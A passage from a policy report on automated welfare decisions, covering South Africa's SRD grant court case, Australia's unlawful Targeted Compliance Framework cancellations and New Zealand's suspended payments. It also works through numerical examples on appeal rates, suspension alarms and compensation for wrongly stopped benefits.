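| Where the fact came from, and when | The vehicle register, copied on 3 March |
| The rule | Households that own a car don't qualify |
| What would change the result | Proof that the car belongs to someone else or that the household has sold it |
| How to reply | By phone, by post, online or at any office, by 20 May |

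A risk score can't fill the second row, because it isn't a fact about the household. If the agency can't name a fact that makes the household ineligible under the rules, it may have grounds to investigate but not to refuse. The Arkansas evidence comes from fixed rules, which are easier to explain than a learned model.

### South Africa's online-only grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant in May 2020 for unemployed adults without other support during the pandemic. It paid R350 a month at first and now pays R370, about US$23. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) runs it.

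New rules in April 2022 made online applications compulsory and lowered the income limit from R595 to R350 a month. If a bank check and a government database disagreed, the bank check prevailed. According to the North Gauteng High Court's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), applications fell from over 15.8 million in March 2022 to just over 8.1 million in April, and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million.

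SASSA approved 69 percent of applications in both months, so the fall came from people who no longer applied. Some may have earned too much under the new limit, and others may have been unable to use the online form. An appeal could not have helped either group, because SASSA had not refused them. After a legal challenge, the government raised the limit to R624 in August 2022. By March 2023 applications had recovered to 14 million, but SASSA approved only 8.3 million of them, or 59 percent.

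Each month, software checks applicants against tax, unemployment insurance, student aid and other records, and checks with the banks how much money they received. The bank check counts every deposit as income. If a woman's brother sends her R700 for a funeral, or her child's father pays R700 in maintenance, she is over the limit. The *SRD court case synopsis* (2023) from the Institute for Economic Justice (IEJ), the think tank that brought the case with the campaign group #PayTheGrants, also objects to judging each month alone. Someone who earns R700 in one month and nothing in the next two averages R233 a month, yet loses a month's grant. Robodebt made the opposite mistake by averaging income that should have been assessed period by period.

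These checks add up deposits and look for a person in a list, which requires no machine learning. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley argues that AI systems could bring the same risks. That seems right, because a machine learning model that treated a loan from a neighbour as wages would refuse the same people.

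### An appeal that barred new evidence

An SRD applicant had 90 days to appeal online to an independent tribunal. But the regulations barred her from submitting anything she hadn't given SASSA when she applied. If the unemployment insurance database listed payments she had never received, she couldn't send a letter to show that. She also couldn't explain that a deposit was a loan.

According to the IEJ, between 0.5 and 0.83 percent of the appeals lodged from July to October 2022 succeeded. People lodged 1.2 to 1.5 million appeals each month against refusals for having too much money, and none succeeded. Even if SASSA had been wrong in only one in 10,000 of these cases, at least 120 appeals a month should have succeeded. Since none did, the tribunal evidently couldn't detect SASSA's errors.

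The Citizen reported that the department responsible for the appeals had approved about 112,000 of roughly 10 million in a financial year. The department called this 2 percent, though it is closer to 1. Its director of appeals credited better data validation and said most people now realised that appealing might not help. People who believe that will stop appealing even when SASSA has wrongly refused them.

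In August 2026, the government's lawyers told the appeal court that people can also correct a mistake by updating the database concerned, because SASSA tells them why they were refused. This sends a person with no income from one office to another to correct records she doesn't control. The High Court had already called it absurd to put that duty on applicants, because the databases belong to the government.

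An agency should accept the person's evidence directly, correct its own decision at once, and pass the correction to whoever holds the record. It should also mark the case so that next month's check doesn't repeat the refusal. Any appeal should go to someone who took no part in the first decision and has the power to overturn it. That person also needs to be able to consider new evidence, because a tribunal that consults the same databases again will usually get the same answer.

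### The January 2025 judgment

Judge Leonard Twala found for the applicants on 23 January 2025. By then the government had conceded that the appeal was too narrow and should become a complete rehearing with new evidence. Twala thought even that would leave people waiting too long. He agreed with the government that a programme this large needs safeguards against fraud, and that SASSA may ask applicants how they support themselves. But he concluded that officials had designed the barriers to keep eligible people out and save money.

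| Rule or practice | Order |
|---|---|
| Online-only applications | People may also apply at SASSA offices |
| Every deposit counts as income | Only regular money from work, business or investments counts as income |
| Automated bank and database checks | The provisions that authorise them are invalid |
| No new evidence on appeal | The court deleted the word "not", so that people may submit it |
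| Payment only while the budget lasts | Invalid |
| Approved applicants who go unpaid | Unlawful, and SASSA must produce a plan within four months |
| A grant of R370 and an income limit of R624 | Invalid, and the minister must produce a plan within four months to raise both |

The order on unpaid applicants mattered because 10 to 15 percent of the people SASSA had approved didn't receive their money each month. The government asked for about two years to fix the problem, and Twala refused because many of those affected didn't know where their next meal would come from.

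Twala's ruling on the checks is the most open to objection. The applicants had suggested, as an alternative, that SASSA disregard bank results until it fixed the faults. He instead struck down the provisions for both kinds of check, which would leave SASSA with applicants' own declarations and a questionnaire. A rule that let SASSA question applicants about a deposit, but not refuse them because of it, would have kept some protection against fraud.

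### The government's appeal

In March 2025 the North Gauteng High Court let the government appeal against the whole judgment. In June 2026 the IEJ complained in *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026) that the government still hadn't carried out the orders. It also accused the Treasury of pressing SASSA to extend the same checks to grants for children, disabled people and the elderly.

The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Gilbert Marcus, for the Treasury, argued that the country couldn't afford to do more and that the High Court had intruded on the government's power to decide its spending. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) gives his estimate of the extra cost as R93 billion to R109 billion. *South Africa* (Damons, 2026) gives a range of R93 billion to R139 billion, depending on how far the grant and the income limit rise. Both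 ranges are far above the roughly R38 billion a year it costs to pay 8.5 million people R370 a month.

The applicants' counsel, Jason Brickhill, replied that the Treasury had presented the largest possible sums without context. The R20 increase in 2024 cost about R2 billion, less than 1 percent of spending on social assistance. The Treasury's estimate is also mostly the cost of paying a larger grant to more people, so it is a weak reason for not letting people prove that they qualify under the present rules.

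Marcus defended the checks as a way to prevent fraud and waste, and said that a system handling millions of applications had to make some compromises. Herman van Eeden, for SASSA and its parent department, said that replacing automation with staff would cause "administrative paralysis", with about 15 million people on the system. His argument has some force. By Brickhill's figures there are about a million appeals a month, and at 15 minutes each, SASSA would need nearly 1,900 full-time staff to hear them. But there are so many appeals partly because SASSA uses the checks to refuse people without asking them anything first.

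Brickhill told the court that database errors may wrongly exclude as many as 33 percent of applicants, and that 99 percent of appeals fail. Both figures come from the parties who brought the case. The appeals figure fits the department's own count, but the exclusion figure is less certain. The evidence before the High Court included a similar estimate of 35 percent, from a 2021 report by a South African research unit and a Treasury team. They reasoned that using employment data one to two years old would wrongly reject about 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, because so many move in and out of work. No one had investigated a sample of refusals to see how many were wrong. Van Eeden acknowledged that outdated databases can wrongly exclude people, and pointed to appeals as the remedy.

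The judges asked why people who couldn't afford a phone had to apply online. The government pointed to kiosks in SASSA offices, but Brickhill said these were only a pilot. The Global Center on AI Governance, which the court had admitted to give an independent view, argued that when an automated system refuses people support they need to survive, they must be given individual reasons they can understand.

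The court reserved its decision. Damons (2026) reported on 25 November, in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*, that the court still hadn't ruled. About 8 million people receive the grant, which the government has extended to March 2028.

### Payment during an appeal, and arrears

Suppose the agency in the example programme acts on a record match and stops payments to 48,000 households, 20,000 of them wrongly and 28,000 rightly. Of the wrongly stopped households, 15 percent (3,000) appeal, as do 5 percent (1,400) of the others. If each appeal takes three months and the agency keeps paying everyone who appeals, it spends 1.32 million, of which 900,000 goes to entitled households and 420,000 to households that aren't entitled. If it pays nobody during appeals, the 3,000 entitled households that appealed miss three payments each.

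By the measure of harm used earlier, paying is better if wrongly stopping one household's payments does at least half as much harm as making one wrong payment. Black's objection becomes stronger if people appeal just to keep the money. If all 28,000 ineligible households did so, the agency would pay them 8.4 million over the three months, and paying would be justified only if a wrongful stop did more than nine times as much harm as a wrong payment.

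The agency can discourage such appeals by deciding them quickly, starting with those that one document would settle. It should be careful about demanding the money back from people who lose, because the threat would also frighten entitled people out of appealing. New applicants have no payment to continue, so they need a fast decision or an emergency payment.

When someone wins an appeal, the agency should pay arrears from the first missed payment without making them apply. It also has to exclude the arrears from its income checks. Three months of SRD arrears come to R1,110, so software that counted the deposit as income would put the person over the R624 limit.

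Money can make up for a late payment more easily than for care that never came. In *Elder v. Putnam* (US District Court, Eastern District of Arkansas, 2021), Ginger Elder had received a notice ending her home care in March 2019. The state withdrew the notice in June 2020 and gave her about 30 hours of care a week. Her lawyers argued that this didn't compensate her for the care and medical treatment she had gone without. *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (Legal Aid of Arkansas, 2023) describes a settlement with three disabled people over such cuts, in which the state also promised changes to prevent more. For services like these, continuing the help during a dispute matters more than paying arrears afterwards.

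### How few errors appeals correct

Suppose an agency wrongly stops payments to 20,000 households, 3,000 of them appeal, and 60 percent of those appeals succeed. The agency corrects 1,800 decisions, or 9 percent of its mistakes, and leaves 18,200 households without their money. Even if every appeal succeeded, it would correct only 3,000. In general, if a share *a* of wrongly refused people appeal and a share *w* of those who appeal win, appeals correct a share *aw* of the errors. With a 60 percent success rate, 83 percent of the households would have to appeal for the agency to correct half its errors.

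An appeal rate of 15 percent is not too pessimistic. South Africa has about 15 million people on the SRD system and pays about 8.5 million, so a million appeals a month is roughly 15 percent of those it doesn't pay. People may not appeal because they didn't understand the letter, missed the deadline, expected to lose or assumed the computer must be right.

Courts can help people before they have exhausted an agency's own appeals. In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld an order temporarily blocking the cuts and ruled that the claimants didn't have to go through the department's appeals first. But the claimants had to sue with the help of lawyers, which most people who lose a benefit don't do.

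### What to correct unasked

When an appeal succeeds, the agency should record what caused the mistake. A caseworker who misread one payslip may have harmed only one person, but an outdated register, a wrong legal rule or a coding error will have harmed everyone in the same position, whether or not they complained. The agency should find those people without waiting for them to apply, resume their payments, pay the arrears and then tell them.

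Suppose 12,000 of the 20,000 wrongful stops came from a vehicle register that still listed cars after their owners had sold them. Once a few appeals reveal this, the agency can find everyone affected and resume all 12,000 payments. If appeals correct 9 percent of the other 8,000 stops, or 720, the total is 12,720, or 64 percent. Doubling the appeal rate to 30 percent, without looking for others affected by the same error, would correct only 3,600. By contrast, under Robodebt, Australia's welfare department accepted individual tribunal rulings but kept using the method the tribunal had rejected.

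An agency can identify everyone affected by an error only if it has kept, for each decision, the data it used, their source and date, and the software version. In Arkansas, the agency would have needed a list of everyone with diabetes or cerebral palsy whose home-care hours the tool had set. If an agency can't tell exactly whom an error affected, it should resume payment to everyone who might be affected while it checks.

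### Reading appeal statistics

The table shows three appeal processes for the same 20,000 wrongful stops and 28,000 correct ones. The first is the one just described. In the other two, appealing is so easy that 60 percent of the wrongly stopped households and half of the correctly stopped ones do it. The third process bars new evidence, so only 1 percent of the wrongly stopped households that appeal can win.

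| Process | Appeals | Successful | Success rate | Share of errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to use, allows new evidence | 4,400 | 1,800 | 41% | 9% |
| Easy to use, allows new evidence | 26,000 | 7,200 | 28% | 36% |
| Easy to use, bars new evidence | 26,000 | 120 | 0.5% | 0.6% |

The second process corrects four times as many errors as the first, despite a lower success rate. The third has a success rate similar to South Africa's in 2022, although about 42 percent of the agency's decisions were wrong. A low rate may mean that the decisions are good, that many ineligible people appeal, or that the tribunal can't see the evidence. A high rate may mean that the agency makes many mistakes, or that only people with very strong cases manage to appeal. A fall in the number of appeals is just as ambiguous, because people may have given up.

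To tell these apart, the agency needs the error rate from the audit of refusals described earlier, which includes people who never appealed. For each reason for refusal, it should publish that rate alongside the number of appeals, how many succeeded, how many of those succeeded because of new evidence, and how long appeals take. If an audit finds that 20 percent of refusals for excess income are wrong and almost no appeals against them succeed, the agency should stop refusing people for that reason until it has fixed the appeals process.

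## Monitoring the live system, switching it off and repaying losses

An agency can do everything right before launch and still end up with a faulty system, because the conditions it tested the system under will change. Appeals reveal some of the resulting errors, but only after people have lost money, so someone has to look for each kind of change.

| What changes | Example | Who should notice | How |
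|---|---|---|---|
| The law | Officials gain discretion over a penalty | The lawyer and engineer responsible for that rule | Trace every rule in the software to the legal provision it applies |
| The data | A register stops sending deaths from one district | The team that runs the data exchange | Compare the number and age of incoming records with earlier months |
| The model | The supplier installs a new version | The agency's own engineers | Run the same test cases through both versions |
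| The population | A recession brings in people who have never claimed before | Analysts who study the caseload | Audit a random sample of decisions for each group |
| Staffing | Claimants' replies pile up unread | Office managers | Track the age of the oldest unread reply |

Officials can easily miss a change in the law because the software keeps running as before. In Australia, they overlooked one for 17 months.

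### Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework

The Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in July 2018, is a set of rules and software for penalising people on unemployment benefits who miss required tasks, such as job applications and appointments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for it. Private companies that help people find work record many of the missed tasks, and Services Australia, which pays the benefits, decides on the penalties. Someone who keeps missing tasks enters a "penalty zone", where the first failure costs one week's benefit and the second costs two. After the third, the person loses the payment altogether, and has to wait four weeks and apply again.

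The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains how the final penalty worked. An official decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If there was no such excuse, the official recorded the failure and the software cancelled the payment at once. That was lawful until 8 April 2022, when an amendment changed "must" to "may". From then on, officials had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate even if the person had no excuse. It might not be, for example, if someone missed a morning appointment but came in later that day. Nobody changed the software, so it went on cancelling payments as soon as an official recorded a failure.

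An official was therefore involved in every case, but neither the official nor the software addressed the question that the law required a decision on. It isn't clear whether software could lawfully have made that decision, because Australian courts haven't settled whether an official must exercise every discretion personally.

DEWR had itself asked for the amendment and thought it only described existing practice. Its policy staff assumed the lawyers knew how the software worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff knew the new wording didn't support automated decisions. In April 2021, Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" that they meet. DEWR replied that it intended no change to the process, and the Ombudsman found no record of further objections.

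Routine checks missed the problem because DEWR tested each software release against its business rules, the written instructions for what the software should do, and those rules didn't reflect the amendment either. DEWR would have found the error by testing one invented case in which an official wants to continue the payment of a person with no excuse, because the software had no way to record that decision.

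### From the first warning to the pause

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Outside lawyers advising DEWR on something else point out the problem |
| March 2024 | DEWR receives draft legal advice on it |
| 4 July 2024 | DEWR pauses these cancellations without announcing it |
| 24 September 2024 | DEWR pauses another kind of cancellation, for failing to get back in touch within four weeks |
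| 27 November 2024 | DEWR tells the Ombudsman's office about the unlawful cancellations |
| 26 February 2025 | The head of DEWR describes them to a Senate committee |
| 5 and 6 March 2025 | DEWR pauses cancellations for losing a job through one's own conduct, and reductions for repeatedly missing tasks |
| 21 March 2025 | DEWR announces the March pauses |

DEWR took almost six weeks after the first warning to formally ask for advice. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have paused cancellations immediately, but thought the draft advice made the problem certain enough for DEWR to act in March 2024.

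The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) counts 985 unlawful decisions affecting 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024. If the rate was steady, at about eight a week, about 350 of the decisions came after the first warning. DEWR later repaid people an average of A$1,445, so pausing in September 2023 would have cost about A$500,000 if the lawyers had been wrong. By waiting for certainty, DEWR put the risk on people who could lose their only income for at least four weeks. First Nations people made up 46 percent of those affected, compared with 16 percent of people using the same employment services.

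### Faulty repairs and an unreliable pause

The software also had faults unrelated to the 2022 amendment. Two of them kept 1,165 people in the penalty zone too long. DEWR's IT staff identified the first in April 2020, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, but DEWR did not finish fixing both until September 2023. The fix caused a new fault, which led to 99 wrong penalties for 73 people. Brookes reports in *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* that DEWR has repaid more than A$1.2 million to 1,280 people for software faults.

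DEWR hired the consultancy Deloitte to examine the system. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) describes a system meant to keep its rules in one place, where staff could change them. Engineers had instead written many changes directly into the code, which left thousands of lines of duplicated and conflicting instructions. DEWR had no full record of which parts of the code depended on each other, so each correction risked breaking something else.

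Deloitte also found that in two of the three incidents it examined, the software did what its designers had specified in 2018, but the designers had translated the policy wrongly. Tests of whether code matches its specification can't find such a mistake, so the agency also has to compare the specification with the law.

On 24 September 2024, DEWR decided to pause cancelling the payments of people who failed to get back in touch, but another 45 people later lost their payments for that reason. DEWR blamed its internal processes and added daily manual checks. A pause would be safer if the payment system rejected any cancellation made under the suspended provision. Staff could test this on the first day by trying to cancel a fictitious claimant's payment.

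DEWR is restarting the framework in stages. Garbutt-Young reported in *System that cancelled welfare payments taken offline* that DEWR took the software offline for several months in 2026 for a major upgrade. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Duggan, the head of the department, said each paused part would resume only once he was satisfied that it would operate lawfully. On 26 October 2026, DEWR resumed cancelling payments for failing to get back in touch and suspending payments for refusing work.

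The cancellations that led to the investigation remain paused and are expected to resume in early 2027. In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), DEWR promises that human decision-makers will first consider circumstances such as domestic violence and the risk of homelessness. This human review needs testing as much as the software does, because an official was already involved in the unlawful cancellations.

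### New Zealand's suspended payments

New Zealand wrongly suspended payments to many more people in 2026, but mainly because of a gap in a new law and a backlog of paperwork. Since March, the Ministry of Social Development (MSD) has had to check each year whether about 330,000 people are still receiving the right amount. MSD suspends payments to anyone who doesn't reply in time.

MSD's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026) identifies two causes. Officials had failed to include a clause protecting pensioners' and veterans' Winter Energy Payment, which helps with heating bills, so 16,270 people had it wrongly suspended. The ministry had also expected about a third of replies to report a change in circumstances, but about 80 percent did. Staff fell behind, and payments stopped for 2,460 people on a main benefit and 11,990 receiving supplementary help, such as money for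 rent, even though they had replied. The payment errors totalled NZ$2.5 million (Otago Daily Times, *Review into benefit botch-up finds payment errors of $2.5m*).

It is less clear how much automation contributed. *Greens call on Upston to front up over welfare cuts* (Menéndez March, 2026), a statement by an opposition politician, partly blames automated decisions. *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (Public Service Association, 2026), from the union that represents ministry staff, describes the change as "processed by real people" and blames job cuts. *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut but the ministry says some* (News Wire, 2026) reports that, according to the official note accompanying the bill, the government expected automated decisions to handle parts of the reviews.

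In its published findings, the ministry doesn't mention automated decisions or explain whether software triggered each suspension. The only technical fault it describes is in email alerts that should have told people they had new letters. On this evidence, automation may have carried out the suspensions, but it wasn't the main cause. Staff working through the same backlog under the same law could have made the same errors.

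According to Oliver, the ministry acknowledged that it had suspended some payments because it hadn't finished processing people's replies by the deadline. The software or clerk that enforces a deadline should check whether a reply has arrived, not whether someone has processed it, so that a backlog doesn't cost claimants money.

As in Australia, someone noticed the problem early. Waatea News' *MSD KNEW WITHIN TWO DAYS* reports that a staff member raised the Winter Energy Payment problem on 30 April 2026, two days after the payments began, but senior leaders didn't learn its full extent until 13 August. News Wire's *Winter energy payment error was raised inside MSD in April* (2026), an AI-written article, adds that staff and clients who asked about it were told the system was working as the law required. The review reportedly called that answer "technically correct", but MSD should have checked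 whether Parliament had meant to stop pensioners' heating money.

### Who does what

Each system needs one owner who can stop it without the agreement of the project team or the supplier. Deloitte found that nobody at DEWR was responsible for the combined effect of policy and software changes. Every warning that a decision may be unlawful, whether from a lawyer or a clerk, should reach the owner within a day. She should then pause the affected decisions or record why she hasn't and when she will decide again. A deputy needs the same power when the owner is away.

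A separate internal team should check random cases from start to finish, including the legal basis for each step, and count how often staff overturn earlier decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that Services Australia often overturned decisions by the private employment companies, and that DEWR supervised those companies poorly.

The agency also needs an outside auditor. Deloitte's review shows what an auditor can find with access to code, documents and staff. But DEWR commissioned it only in December 2024, after the first two pauses, and it excluded legal judgments about individual cases. A standing auditor should be able to choose which cases to examine, run tests on a copy of the system and publish the results. The agency should also have to tell the auditor about any pause when it happens, because DEWR took almost five months to tell the Ombudsman about its first one.

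None of this works if the supplier's rights keep the evidence secret, as they did with Telangana's record-matching system. An agency should settle these terms before it signs a contract:

| Contract term | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The agency holds a log of every decision, with the data and software version used | It can find everyone affected by an error |
| The agency can inspect the code and give auditors access | It can explain decisions and test them against the law |
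| The supplier gives notice of every update and keeps the previous version available | It can test the change and reverse it |
| The agency can pause any rule itself | It doesn't have to wait for the supplier |
| The supplier hands over data and documentation when the contract ends | It can correct old decisions after changing suppliers |

The EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for this purpose. Australia's unlawful cancellations continued for 27 months, and its compensation scheme now covers some decisions from December 2020. An agency should keep logs for at least as long as people can challenge a decision or claim compensation.

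If the system uses a language model that runs on the supplier's computers, the contract should also guarantee enough time to test a replacement before the supplier withdraws the old version.

### Public registers and Australia's promised rules

A public register lists the automated systems that a government uses, so that claimants, journalists and auditors know what to ask about. Britain has required central departments to publish records of such systems since 2024. In March 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that the register had only 33 records that January. The Dutch register contains the misleading entry on Amsterdam's Smart Check described earlier.

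These registers can be incomplete or misleading because agencies write their own entries. An outside auditor could check whether a register is complete by comparing it with software contracts and budgets. Each entry should also give the date of the last audit, the error rate it found and any pause in the system's use, so readers can tell whether the system still works as described.

Australia doesn't yet have a general law for automated decisions, although the Robodebt royal commission recommended one in July 2023. The government set out its plan for rules in July 2026. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes a rival private member's bill, which she introduced on 7 September. The bill would require agencies to disclose where they use automated decisions, let people override high-risk ones, and give those affected a fast review. Such bills rarely pass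 without government support.

Chaney's main example is funding for aged care. She argues that for most of a year, staff couldn't override an algorithm's results even when they were wrong. The government changed this under pressure from the Senate, but only for results that are "clearly incorrect". That limit could leave out many errors, because a wrong result can look plausible.

A narrower duty under the Privacy Act takes effect on 10 December 2026. Organisations, including federal agencies, will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of automated decisions they make that could significantly affect people, and what kinds of personal information they use to make them. The privacy regulator publishes guidance on the Act and can enforce it. This will make some systems easier to find, but the information will be spread across many policies. The duty does not require organisations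 to publish error rates or give people a right to human review.

Passing a law may not be enough to put safeguards in place. The 2022 act that introduced the discretion also required the head of DEWR to set binding safeguards for digital employment services, called the Digital Protections Framework. DEWR drafted them, then delayed them so they would fit wider rules that the government was still developing. The Commonwealth Ombudsman rejected that reason because DEWR could have issued safeguards and revised them later. DEWR consulted the public on a new draft in September 2026, more than four years after the act, and was still considering the responses in late October.

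### An alarm for suspensions

Suppose the system in the example programme normally suspends 200 households a week. If the suspensions are independent of each other, the weekly count has a standard deviation of about √200, or 14. A common threshold is three standard deviations above the average:

200 + 3 × √200 ≈ 242

With weekly checks, chance alone would push the count above 242 about once in 11 years, so any higher count should trigger a pause on new suspensions and a check of a random sample.

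Suppose the system tries to suspend 260 households in one week. The agency keeps paying them all and investigates 100 chosen at random. If 30 of those suspensions would have been wrong, the estimate for all 260 is 78, give or take about 18. If earlier audits found that 10 percent of suspensions were wrong, the agency should keep suspensions paused and look for the cause. A false alarm costs little, since paying all 260 households for an extra half-month costs 13,000 at most.

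Real counts usually vary more than this formula allows, for example because many renewals fall due in the same week. The agency should calculate the standard deviation from its own past figures. If it is 25 instead of 14, the threshold should be 275.

A weekly alarm is also slow to detect a small, lasting increase. If the weekly average rises to 220, the count exceeds 242 in only about one week in 15. The agency should also track the total over eight weeks, which is normally 1,600 and should rarely exceed 1,720. An average of 220 would raise that total to about 1,760, so an alarm set at 1,720 would have roughly an 83 percent chance of going off.

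The agency needs separate alarms for each reason and region. It should also investigate unusually low counts, which may mean that a data feed has failed. If a penalty has been paused, even one use of it should trigger an alarm. Such an alarm could have alerted DEWR to the first of the 45 late cancellations.

But no alarm of this kind would have detected the unlawful cancellations after April 2022. The software cancelled payments just as it had before the law changed, so there was no jump to notice. Only comparing the software with the amended law could have revealed the error.

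### Repairing the harm

The agency first has to find everyone affected, through its decision logs rather than complaints. Early counts are often too low. New Zealand's ministry first reported 14,862 people with suspended winter payments, then found more on a second check. To measure the harm from its backlog, the ministry had to go through 51,000 files one by one.

Australia's count of 964 people may rise much further, because it covers only those whose payments DEWR cancelled for repeatedly missing tasks. In March 2025, ACOSS, a federation of welfare charities, reported that DEWR had disclosed further failures affecting more than 10,000 people. The Commonwealth Ombudsman cites a Guardian report of an analysis that puts the number of people with illegally cancelled payments above 300,000. Unlike the 964, that number doesn't come from a review of each file.

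The agency should next restore current payments, before it calculates arrears, because a family without money for food needs its next payment more than an exact account of the ones it missed. If people whose payments were cancelled would normally have to apply again, as in Australia, the agency should waive that step.

The agency should then repay the missed benefit without requiring people to apply. In its first compensation process, DEWR reviewed the 964 people's files itself. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended compensation for 651 and repaid 604 of them a total of A$872,964. It left out people whose payments it thought an official would have cancelled anyway, unless they could supply further information that changed its view.

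The Ombudsman considered this unfair because DEWR had caused the error and then expected people to find evidence that was sometimes more than three years old. DEWR's first letter didn't tell them when or why it had cancelled their payment. Those who had also paid late fees or borrowed money had to make a separate claim.

DEWR had a reason to exclude some people, since a lawful decision might also have gone against them. But paying the other 313 people the same average amount would have cost only about A$450,000. Repaying everyone in a group that small would have been simpler and fairer.

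In 2026 DEWR adopted a different process for other types of cancellation. In its *Principles of compensation*, DEWR accepts several of the Ombudsman's points. People can now claim all their losses at once, the letters should explain the original decision, and DEWR has funded a legal advice network for claimants. According to DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework*, a written statement is usually enough for the missed benefit and for up to A$250 in other losses. Larger claims need more evidence. DEWR began sending invitations in October 2026 and aims to decide each claim within 90 days.

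However, people now have to apply even for the benefit they missed. Many won't, judging by Robodebt, where fewer than a third of those affected registered for the second settlement. Repaying everyone automatically would cost about A$430 million at the earlier average, if the 300,000 estimate is right. Some of those people had probably found work and no longer needed the benefit. But DEWR plans to consider whether a person had a job, other earnings or another benefit at the time, and it should often be able to check this in government records. It could repay people automatically where the records show no other income, and ask only the rest to apply.

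An agency needs legal authority to compensate people for harm beyond the money it owes them, and it should secure that authority before launch. According to News Wire, New Zealand's ministry paid the arrears but couldn't pay anything extra because the law doesn't authorise compensation for a wrongly suspended benefit. A pensioner who borrowed money to heat her home, for example, would have to pay the interest herself.

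Finally, the agency should publish the cause of a failure as soon as it finds it, with the number of people affected and the dates. New Zealand's ministry published its review four weeks after senior leaders learned how serious the problem was. DEWR didn't announce its first pause for months, and in February 2025 Services Australia was still sending letters warning people that they could lose their payments under the paused rule. Those people may have gone without other things to prepare for a penalty that would not be applied.
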